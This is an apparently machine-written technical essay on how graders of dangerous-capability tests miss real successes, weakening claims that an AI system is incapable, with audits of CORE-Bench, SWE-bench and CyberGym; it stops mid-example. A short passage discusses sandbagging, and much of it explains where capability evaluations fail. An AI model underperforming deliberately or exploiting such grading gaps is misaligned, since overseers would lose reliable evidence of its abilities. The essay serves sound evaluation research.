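# False Negatives in Automated Grading of Dangerous-Capability Tests, and Their Effect on Claims That an AI System Is Incapable

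## Inability arguments and the grader's place in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms. In 2024 several research groups proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The simplest version is the inability argument, which is that the system lacks the skill to cause the harm, so it does not much matter who uses it or what they ask of it.

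*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard structure for inability arguments. The claim has to hold even if the developer released the model openly and removed every restriction on it, and even after someone fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the dangerous tasks. A model that has the skill but refuses to use it does not qualify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a looser definition that groups trained refusals and lack of skill under one "intrinsic" heading. The strict definition is more useful for reading test scores because a little extra training can remove a refusal.

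*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) described inability as developers' primary ground for saying that current systems could not cause catastrophic harm. Two years later, that argument is harder to make for some models. OpenAI (2026) puts its model GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which leaves little room for a cyber inability argument about that model. Anthropic still makes an inability claim in *Claude Fable 5*, a system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) from June 2026. The company judges that its Mythos 5 model falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Some of the inability arguments still in use therefore rest on close judgments, which a measurement error can change.

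The measurement depends on a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt at a task counts as a success. A false negative occurs when the grader marks a real success as a failure, which makes the system look less capable than it is.

### From risk model to claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents the most fully developed inability argument. It starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down into narrower claims that evidence can support directly.

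A risk model near the top of the argument specifies an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the template's example, the system helps a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The concern is that the analyst could then perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the profession. The template has developers test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

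Evaluators can't sensibly test this on a real power grid, so the template uses proxy tasks. These are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden random string, the flag. Each suite has thresholds that correspond to the skill of different attackers, ideally set by watching people of known skill attempt the same tasks. The next part of the template is the evaluation setting, which can be fully automated runs, automated runs with some human oversight, or an experiment in which people use the system's help. The result might be that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline. In the template's argument, a low score means the system is bad at the proxy tasks, a system that is bad at them cannot raise the analyst to the apprentice's level, and this risk model therefore gives no cause for concern.

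The grader enters between the runs and the result. A run leaves behind commands, program output and perhaps a submitted string, and something has to turn that into a pass or a fail. With T for the capability threshold, the level of measured performance at which the inability argument no longer holds, the skeleton is this:

1. If the system could give the dangerous help, it would really succeed on at least a share T of the proxy tasks.
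2. It really succeeded on less than T.
3. So it cannot give the dangerous help.

The second premise concerns the true success rate, θ. The evaluation delivers the observed pass rate, p. Putting p in the place of θ is a substitution in the template's own sense, where a claim about one thing stands in for a claim about a similar thing, and it holds only if the failures on record are real failures. Goemans and colleagues ask for independent review to rule out material errors, and they chose capture-the-flag tasks partly because these are "easily gradable". Plenty of other dangerous-capability tests are not. Yet, as UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out, evaluators make the same argument implicitly whenever they use a capability test to show that a system is safe. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which helped to write the template.)

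### Kinds of grader

Fixed checkers, the cheapest graders, apply a rule written in advance. An exact-match checker compares strings. This works well for capture-the-flag challenges, where a random flag has only one correct form, but poorly for numbers. The exact-match scorer discussed in *Grading the Grader* (2026), for example, treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. A numeric-range checker accepts any value close enough to the reference. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, uses this method with a stated tolerance for each value, and a biology evaluation could do the same for a predicted property of a molecule. Software tests run whatever the system built and check how it behaves, for example whether an exploit really gives access to the practice target.

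When the answer is prose, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the attempt. Some judges are given a reference answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported software flaws matched the known evidence about each vulnerability. It agreed with two security PhD students on 48 of 50 sampled findings and wrongly rejected the other two. Other judges are given a rubric, a list of points to look for. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists long-form virology tasks among its tests, and long written answers like these are well suited to a rubric. Human experts are slower, but they are usually the standard against which other graders are checked. In an uplift trial, which measures how much a model's help improves people's performance, a biologist might read the participants' written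 plans and judge whether each would work.

Some evaluations also require an attempt to pass more than one grader. In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, an attempt passes only if its numbers pass test scripts and a reviewer agent judges that it meets every essential item on a rubric. Requiring both reduces false passes but increases false failures. If two independent graders each recognise 90% of real successes, only 81% of real successes will pass both.

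### Four outcomes and three denominators

Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at a suite of hacking tasks, and someone reviews each attempt thoroughly enough to find out what really happened.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 19 (true positive) | 3 (false positive) | 22 |
| Grader fails it | 6 (false negative) | 72 (true negative) | 78 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

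"Positive" means that the system achieved the task. Here θ is 25% and p is 22%. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real successes that the grader marks as successes (19 of 25, or 76%), so the false negative rate is 24%. Specificity, c, is the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures (72 of 75, or 96%), so the false positive rate is 4%. The missed-success share, m, is the share of attempts marked as failures that were really successes (6 of 78, or 7.7%).

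The same six wrongly failed attempts can be 24% of the real successes, 7.7% of the failing verdicts and 6% of all attempts, and people call each of these figures the false negative rate. An evaluation might report 22 passes in 100 attempts, three of them wrongly passed, and "24% false negatives" with no denominator. If that means 24% of real successes, the grader missed six and the true success rate is 25%. If it means 24% of failing verdicts, the grader missed about 19 and the true rate is about 38%. If it means 24% of all attempts, the grader missed 24 and the true rate is 43%. With a threshold of 30%, the inability claim holds under the first reading and fails under the other two.

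The measures also differ in how well they carry over from one model to another. The missed-success share measured on one model is little guide to its value on the next, because m = (1 − s)θ / (1 − p) changes with the skill of the system under test even when the grader stays the same. With the sensitivity and specificity above, m is 1.3% for a system that really succeeds 5% of the time and 50% for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

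Published figures mix these measures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic graders for training, gives three numbers for rule-based answer checkers within a few lines of each other, but they have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the checkers. The first is an average recall (sensitivity) of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics, which means the checkers miss 7% to 14% of correct answers. The second, 38.5%, is a missed-success share from *TinyV* (2025), where two language models agreed that 87,000 of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The third, 10.4%, matches a count in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) of 52 misses among 500 right and wrong answers combined.

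A table of all four grading outcomes makes clear what a miss rate is a percentage of. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives such a table for an LLM judge on legal questions, from which the judge's misses can be calculated as 10.8% of all answers, 15% of correct answers and 28.5% of rejected answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) lacks a full table and reports that its judge, which looked for unsafe responses, missed "1 in 10 violations". That figure is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses (9.6%), many of which contained no violation. The paper's precision and agreement figures imply about 194 violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

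### Low scores with other causes

A system can score badly for reasons that have nothing to do with the grader, and fixing the grader does nothing about them.

Weak elicitation means that poor prompts, missing tools or too little effort kept evaluators from drawing out a skill the system had. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common memory bug) in one benchmark, but 71% at the first attempt when another team wrapped the same model in better supporting software. On this account, the original grading was correct because the early attempts did fail. Similarly, UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use.

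Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also produces real failures. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic said it had found no explicit instances but conceded that its checks could easily miss sandbagging that was subtle enough.

Some benchmark tasks are impossible to solve. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe one that asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. They audited 150 attempts that benchmarks had scored as failures and found 122 genuine failures, 16 false negatives, 7 broken tasks and 5 cases that the evidence could not settle. This puts m at about 10.7% (16 of 150). Sensitivity can't be calculated from the audit because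 they sampled no passing attempts.

When the answer key is wrong, a failed question can be classed as either a broken task or a false negative. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong reference solution as a "benchmark error", along with ambiguous questions, and keeps "grader error" for cases where the key was right. That makes sense for repairing a benchmark. For an inability argument, though, the key is part of the grader, and a system that reaches the right answer but is marked wrong because of a bad key has shown the skill. When the physicists corrected the questions and keys in a condensed-matter set but left the LLM judge unchanged, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Only some of that rise can be recovered false negatives, since a clarified question is not quite the same task.

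METR (2024), a research organisation that tests frontier models, classes incorrect automatic scoring as a "spurious" failure, along with refusals and crashed environments. It tells evaluators to fix such failures and rerun the task, or else count the run as a success. This is a sensible way to count them, but the causes need to be investigated differently. If the log is complete, the transcript usually contains evidence of a false negative, because the system did what the task required, but it can't show what the system would have produced with a better prompt.

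### Why a missed success does more damage

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success proves the system can do at least that much, while a failure does not establish an upper limit on what it can do. An inability argument relies almost entirely on failures, so it already uses the weaker kind of evidence. In a false negative, the grader marks a success as a failure, so evidence that could have refuted the argument is counted as support for it.

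A false positive makes the system look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may add safeguards or delay a release needlessly. Such errors are fairly common. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found on 18 software tasks that agents' code often worked but was not usable as it stood, so automatic scoring may overstate what agents can do in practice. But a developer has much more reason to check the transcript after an alarming pass than after a fail that everyone hoped for.

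Grading errors have the opposite effect when they occur in the human baseline. If the threshold comes from the scores of people who attempted the same tasks, a false positive in those scores raises the threshold and makes it easier to argue that the system is incapable.

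## Fixed checkers that reject valid solutions

Whoever writes a fixed checker has to describe every acceptable solution before anyone has attempted the task. A false negative is an output that achieves the task but that the checker rejects. If the task is to find a random flag, the checker accepts exactly the valid outputs. But most tasks have many valid solutions, and the checker's author usually starts from one of them, such as a published result, a merged code change or the input that caused a historical crash. The checker covers that solution and the variations the author thought of, so a system that finds a different valid solution is marked as failing.

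Sensitivity is then the probability that a valid output falls inside A, which depends on both the rule and how the tested system solves tasks. If a system solves tasks much as the task author did, even a narrow rule will accept nearly all of its valid solutions. The same rule may reject many valid solutions from a system that works differently, so a sensitivity measured on one model may not hold for another.

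### Numeric ranges that are too tight

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets the paper's code and data, installs the software, runs it and answers questions about the output. Many results vary slightly from run to run, so CORE-Bench accepts any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time. The interval is based on three manual runs of each task.

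The usual formula for such an interval, from three runs with standard deviation d, is

mean ± 4.3 × d × √(1 + 1/3), or roughly mean ± 5d.

This is generous for a noisy result, but the rule is unintentionally strictest when the result is most reproducible. If the three runs give exactly the same number, d is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The checker then rejects a value that differs in the tenth decimal place, which can happen when an agent runs the same code on a slightly different machine.

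Some correct answers fail even when the formula works as intended, because a 95% interval excludes one correct run in twenty. If a task required three independent values to all fall within their intervals, the checker would fail about 14% of correct reproductions (1 − 0.95³). A tolerance set by hand, like those in ReplicationBench, can't collapse to zero, but it can still be too small.

In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* described how these ranges had affected a strong model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard agent software, and 78% when the security researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That increase came from better elicitation, not from changes to the grading. Carlini also noticed grading errors, and when the benchmark's team checked the disputed answers by hand, the score rose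 to 95%.

The team gave three causes for the errors. Some ranges had collapsed, as described above. Some tasks were underspecified, and the checker rejected valid interpretations of them. And the model often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the team expected. The team also removed one task that could no longer be reproduced because the original paper's code downloaded a dataset from a dead web address. Removing it accounts for a small part of the rise from 78% to 95%.

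The team had planned to open a private test set once an agent passed 80%. This mark was not a safety threshold, but it worked in the same way, and the grading errors were enough to keep the model's automatic score just below it.

When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and the grading faults were much less apparent. According to the team, many such errors surface only with capable agents. An agent that can't install the software never produces a number that could fall outside the accepted range. By the time an agent scored 78%, it was really failing few tasks, and grading errors accounted for most of the 22 points it lost. A developer who validates a checker on last year's model may find hardly any false negatives, then trust the checker on a newer model for which it produces many.

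Scores on the same leaderboard can also differ in how carefully they were graded. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official results page, gives a manually validated score only for the Opus 4.5 run, at 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also running in Claude Code, scored 62% under automatic grading. Some of the gap between the two scores could be grading error that nobody has checked for.

### Tests that require unstated details

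Developers have used ordinary coding benchmarks as evidence about risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company adapted one such benchmark, SWE-bench, for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks catastrophic risks. At the time, the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A checker that rejected working code could therefore make a model look further from that level than it was.

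SWE-bench takes resolved problems from the history of open-source Python projects. The system receives the original problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the system never sees. These are the tests the project's developers wrote when they solved the problem, plus older tests that check that nothing else has broken.

Developers write these tests for one particular change. They already know the names of the new functions and the wording of the error messages, so their tests can depend on these details. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the problem report asks for diagrams that include Python's type hints. The developers' solution added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention, and their test file imports it by name. If a system solves the problem with a helper of another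 name, or without one, the test file crashes on loading and the attempt fails before any test checks what the code does.

In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the system is given a bug report about a function that ignores one of its settings. The test requires the code to issue a warning about the setting, in wording that the developers chose in a discussion the system can't read. OpenAI considered the test nearly impossible for an agent to pass. In 2024 the company also found that some test environments were hard to set up reliably, so tests failed regardless of what the system had written.

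OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests might unfairly reject valid solutions, and 38.3% because the problem statement was underspecified. These figures err on the high side, because one severe rating from any of the three reviewers was enough to flag a task. OpenAI then built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the tasks that passed the review. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

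Part of that increase might have come from the cleaned set being easier. To check, OpenAI compared scores among tasks of similar difficulty and found that they still rose, most clearly for the easier tasks. That supports its conclusion that the original benchmark systematically underestimated what models could do.

### Prompts with more than one valid reading

In the pylint example, the prompt makes the required behaviour clear, and the system fails because of a name. In other tasks, the prompt allows more than one behaviour, but the answer key accepts only one.

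OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, involving a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p. The problem report describes one bug, in which the function misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed that bug and two other problems in a single change, and their tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

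Deciding whether a failure on an unstated requirement is a false negative sometimes takes judgement. A competent engineer fills many gaps in a request by reading the surrounding code and following its conventions, and a system that doesn't do this lacks a real skill. When OpenAI later audited another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, it gave its reviewing agents access to each project's code so they could tell these gaps from requirements that nobody could have inferred. In an argument that a system is incapable, such a failure should count as a grading error only if the system couldn't have inferred the requirement.

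Occasionally the answer key contradicts the prompt. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from the software project flipt. The system has to implement an operator that is true when a value is not in a list. The developers had mistakenly made it behave like its opposite, and the benchmark copied their tests from before they noticed. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and requires the result "false", so a correct implementation fails and one that repeats the developers' bug passes.

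### Rules that accept only the intended target

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 historical flaws in open-source software. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CyberGym* that the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM report its scores in their system cards, so the scores are part of what these companies tell the public about cyber risk. In the main setting, the agent receives the source code of a vulnerable program and a short description of one flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The benchmark compiles the program with sanitizers, which are checks that crash the program when it misuses memory.

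An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The test uses both versions because a crash in the unpatched program could come from any bug. If the crash disappears once the developers have patched the described flaw, that flaw is the likely cause.

The rule fails every input that crashes both the unpatched and patched versions. Such an input may have triggered a different flaw that the patch didn't fix, or reached the described flaw by a route that the patch left open. It may also have triggered the described flaw in the unpatched version, then run past that point in the patched version and crashed on something else. The checker cannot distinguish these cases because both versions crash in all of them.

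Wang and colleagues examined these failures and found that 759 inputs across their evaluation crashed the patched version of a program, and 35 of those still crashed the latest version. After tracing the causes by hand and removing duplicates, they identified nine zero-days, or previously unreported flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. CyberGym had given a failing score to every input that exposed these flaws.

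The paper reports 34 zero-days in total, but the other 25 came from a separate experiment in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the latest versions of 431 projects for any flaw, with no description to match. That experiment did not use the success rule, so its 25 zero-days are evidence of the models' abilities but not of what the checker missed.

Nine zero-days would hardly change a pass rate calculated over thousands of attempts, but they could matter a great deal to a safety case. If the risk model concerns someone who wants to break into critical infrastructure, finding an unreported flaw in current software is more alarming than reproducing one that the developers fixed years ago, but the benchmark gives no credit for the new discovery.

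Wang and colleagues also found, from inputs that crashed both versions, 18 cases in which the developers' patch was incomplete. In these cases, the agent had triggered the described flaw and the patched program still contained it, so the verdict was wrong even by the task's own standard. The researchers replaced the patched program in these tasks with the first version that fully fixed the flaw.

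Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, classify 178 tasks as incomplete fixes, meaning that the described flaw can still be triggered in the patched program. A language model assigned most of these labels by reading the source code, without running an input, so some are probably wrong. An attempt by the GLM-5.3 model supports the label on one task, which involves rawspeed, a library that decodes raw photographs. The program could read past the end of a row of pixels. The developers added the missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but did not fix the matching code for green pixels until later. GLM-5.3's input crashed the unpatched program at the right place, but it scored zero because it also crashed the patched program, apparently through the code for green pixels.

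Ding and Wu also examined the final inputs from a complete GLM-5.3 run, in which the model passed 1,286 tasks and failed 221. Of the failures, 149 had crashed both versions. In the unpatched program, 20 of those had hit the intended flaw and 124 had hit a different one, while five left too little evidence to tell. (The audit also found 89 passes that had hit the wrong flaw, an error in the other direction.) From these counts one can work out how often the checker missed a success, under a narrow and a broad definition of success:

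| What counts as a success | Successes | Missed by the checker | Share of successes missed | Share of failing verdicts (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input triggers the described flaw | 1,207 | 20 | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| The input triggers any flaw that a sanitizer confirms | 1,420 | 144 | 10.1% | 65.2% |

The verdicts on which flaw an input had hit come largely from a language model and a rule that compares crash reports. Nobody has independently validated them, but the difference between the rows is too large for a few mistaken verdicts to explain. The checker is very good under the narrow definition of success, but nearly two-thirds of the failures it recorded count as successes under the broad one.

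Neither definition quite fits a safety case. An attacker doesn't care whether a flaw matches someone's description, which favours the broad definition. But crashing an old program is not the same as taking control of it, and many of those 124 flaws may have been known and fixed for years. Evaluators who cite a CyberGym score in an inability argument need to say which skill they think the system lacks, because the success rule measures only whether it can reproduce a described flaw, not whether it can find flaws.

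### How common strict tests are in coding benchmarks

Most audits of coding benchmarks count faulty tasks rather than false negatives. The two counts differ because an overly strict test may reject some correct solutions and accept others. For example, a correct solution passes the pylint tests if it happens to name its function `get_annotation`.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set it had already cleaned. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that valid solutions didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description never asked for. Including a few with miscellaneous faults, 59.4% of the reviewed tasks were flawed.

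Those percentages apply to a selection of difficult tasks. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and the overly strict tests affect about 49, or 10%. That is still a lot for tasks that had each passed review by three people. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best published scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and an observer could easily have taken the slowdown for a limit on what the models could do.

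The models did pass some of the faulty tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the software's release notes. SWE-bench uses public code, so models can learn the missing details in training. Models shouldn't have seen the details of a secret test of dangerous skills, so an overly strict checker on such a test would probably lower the score by more.

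OpenAI had by then stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by humans then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The company warns that faults like these can misrepresent safety cases.

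However, "broken" covers errors in both directions. Overly strict tests and underspecified or misleading prompts mostly cause false negatives, while tests with low coverage accept incomplete work. The human reviewers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models were passing 80.3% of the benchmark by then, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

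The startup Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that the company drew 30 tasks at random and collected three attempts at each from ten model configurations. An LLM analyser then judged whether each attempt had solved the problem, and it disagreed with the benchmark's tests on about 32% of attempts.

VentureBeat writes that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. These figures are almost certainly shares of all attempts, not false negative and false positive rates. If they were false negative and false positive rates, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not be higher than 24%, but the two figures add up to about 32%.

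The false negative rate must then be higher than 24%, because correct solutions are only some of the attempts. If the tests wrongly failed 24% of attempts and wrongly passed 8.5%, the true success rate is 15.5 points above the observed pass rate. The rest of the conversion depends on what that pass rate was:

| Observed pass rate (p) | True success rate (θ) | Share of correct solutions rejected (1 − s) | Share of failing verdicts that are wrong (m) |
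|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55.5% | 43% | 40% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 37% | 48% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 32% | 60% |

At least 26% of correct solutions were rejected, whatever the pass rate, because at least 8.5% of the attempts were wrong and so at most 91.5% were correct.

These very high rates call for caution. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3%. A language model did the analysis, and if it accepted plausible-looking code too easily, it would have reported false negatives that weren't there. The sample had about 900 attempts but only 30 tasks, so a few badly written tests could shift the result substantially. OpenAI's later audit makes the finding more believable but doesn't confirm it, because that audit counted tasks rather than attempts.

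Tests written specifically to grade AI systems may do much better. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one AI agent plants a bug in a program and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the bug. Two of the researchers read a random 50 of the 158 repairs that had failed only the hidden test. They found 45 real failures, two unclear cases and three false negatives, which puts m at 6% (95% interval 2.1% to 16.2%). All three false negatives came from two tasks about login tokens. In two of the three, the repaired program correctly rejected a bad token but returned a different error code from the one the test required.

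*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) assumed that SWE-bench Verified's tests produce no false negatives. METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and counted every fix that had failed them as one the maintainers would reject. It called this "a fairly reasonable assumption". The assumption is safer than it looks, because METR's standard was whether a maintainer would accept the code into the project, and some fixes that work would not meet it. But it can't be exactly true, because about a tenth of the benchmark has overly strict tests. The error matters less in a study of whether passing scores are too generous than it would in an argument that a system is incapable.

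None of these rates should be applied directly to a biology or cyber test. They differ by a factor of about seven or more between SWE-Duel and Datacurve's audit, even though both concern software repair. Much of the error in the SWE-bench family comes from reusing tests that developers wrote for another purpose, which a capture-the-flag challenge with a random flag doesn't do. A biology task that accepts a predicted value within a narrow range could have the same problem as CORE-Bench, and only an audit of that task's own failures would show to what extent.

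## LLM judges that reject unfamiliar correct answers

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer that nobody wrote down in advance, so it is the obvious remedy for an overly strict checker. This often works in mathematics. In *TinyV*, two language models regraded the answers that a fixed checker had rejected and agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. These answers were wrongly rejected most often because of ordinary words in the answer or the key, and next most often because of differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

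The researchers reviewed 200 of these false negatives by hand and disagreed with one, which shows that the two models rarely accepted a wrong answer together. The review left out every answer that either model had rejected, so it does not show how many correct answers they rejected. The true share of false negatives is probably somewhat higher than 38.5%. The team then trained a small language model to recheck rejected answers, and using it in training improved other models' pass rates by up to 10% on a set of hard-to-grade problems.

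A mathematics problem usually has a short answer and a key, so the judge only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. Tests of dangerous biological or cyber skills often ask for a page of prose, and an LLM judge grading that prose can itself introduce false negatives.

### From answer to verdict

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the standard judging procedure as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate's answer and v the verdict. An ideal judge using this procedure passes any answer that is correct according to r. But an argument that a system is incapable depends on whether its answers are correct in fact, and these standards match only if r covers every correct answer.

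UK AISI has published an example of the instructions it gives a judge. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe tests with open-ended questions that systems answer in 100 to 400 words. Grading proceeds in three steps:

1. The judge receives general instructions, two graded examples, the question, an expert's marking guidance and the answer.
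2. It reasons step by step about how well the answer meets the guidance.
3. It returns one letter, for a correct, partially correct or incorrect answer, or for no answer.

The instructions describe the guidance as "exhaustive" and forbid the judge to use outside information when it marks an answer as correct. The judge must mark an answer incorrect if it contains none of the listed points. It may accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning, but a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will still fail an answer that uses an unfamiliar method or is right for any other reason the expert didn't list. The rule is useful because it stops the judge from giving credit based on its own mistaken beliefs.

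The "no answer" label covers refusals and answers that seem reluctant for safety or legal reasons, and the judge must also choose it whenever it is unsure. A correct answer surrounded by warnings could get this label.

### Comparison with a short list of references

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how many correct answers a reference-based judge rejects. Three versions of an LLM judge graded 998 trivia answers from five older systems against the dataset's reference answers. Two people then assessed 400 of the 998 by looking up the facts, without seeing the references.

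The version that marked answers as either right or wrong rejected 19.8% of the correct answers and accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity was about 80% and its specificity about 97%. The other two versions gave graded scores and were nearly as strict. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset labels incorrect were factually correct.

The judge model could have recognised many of these answers if it had been given more information. In an earlier batch, the researchers found 26 answers that were marked wrong in the dataset but that their annotators judged correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers an average score of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Feng and colleagues applied this principle in a grader that accepts answers matching a reference and otherwise uses a short note compiled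 from Wikipedia. It cut the credit wrongly withheld from correct answers to 8.2%, but the credit wrongly given to incorrect ones rose to 7.3%.

That remedy is harder to apply to a test of dangerous skills. Evaluators may have chosen the questions because the answers aren't on Wikipedia.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

An LLM judge with no reference answer must decide for itself whether a response is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges do this. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Human experts graded 1,200 responses from six language models, and five of the same models then served as judges.

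The researchers measured agreement between judge and experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. These are the results for GPT-4o when it graded one response at a time:

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
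| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was little better than chance when it had no reference and was judging questions it had got wrong. The margins of error are wide (±0.13 or ±0.14 in the bottom row), but all five judges agreed less with the experts on questions they couldn't answer, and all five agreed more when given an expert's reference.

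Kappa does not show whether a judge's errors are passing wrong answers or failing correct ones. A judge that shares the tested system's misconception will pass its wrong answer, and the study found that judges passed more wrong responses when the responses were their own. A judge with a misconception that the system does not share will fail a correct answer. This second error seems more likely when the tested system is stronger than the judge, as is common when a developer has just trained its best model.

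Krumdick and colleagues also edited the experts' references to reach wrong conclusions while keeping their style. The judges then marked many correct responses wrong. A reference from an unrelated question did not have this effect. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. Occasionally, a judge identified the mistake and graded against the reference.

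Newer models also follow the references they are given. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers, and deliberately false solutions moved them further away. References can also contain accidental errors. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references that came with their 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

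### Rubrics that name one method

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, has a fixed checklist for each question that includes what an answer must mention, acknowledge and avoid. Switching from general quality scores to these checklists raised the rank correlation between different LLM judges from 0.35 to 0.82, because the judges were all applying the same list. If the list omits a valid approach, the judges will also agree in rejecting answers that use it. The researchers have not yet compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts.

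In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, two of the three LLM judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60 versus 0.59, on 101 tasks). But the judges and experts were deciding only whether a response met each rubric item, not whether a response that missed an item might still be correct.

An invented example shows how a correct answer gets lost. The question is how someone with ordinary kitchen equipment could find out how much salt a litre of salty water contains. The expert who wrote the rubric had in mind boiling the water away. The system proposes to weigh exactly one litre of the water, prepare litres that contain 10, 20, 30 and 40 grams of salt, weigh those as well, and see where the unknown one falls. This works, because saltier water is heavier. An answer has to meet all three items to pass:

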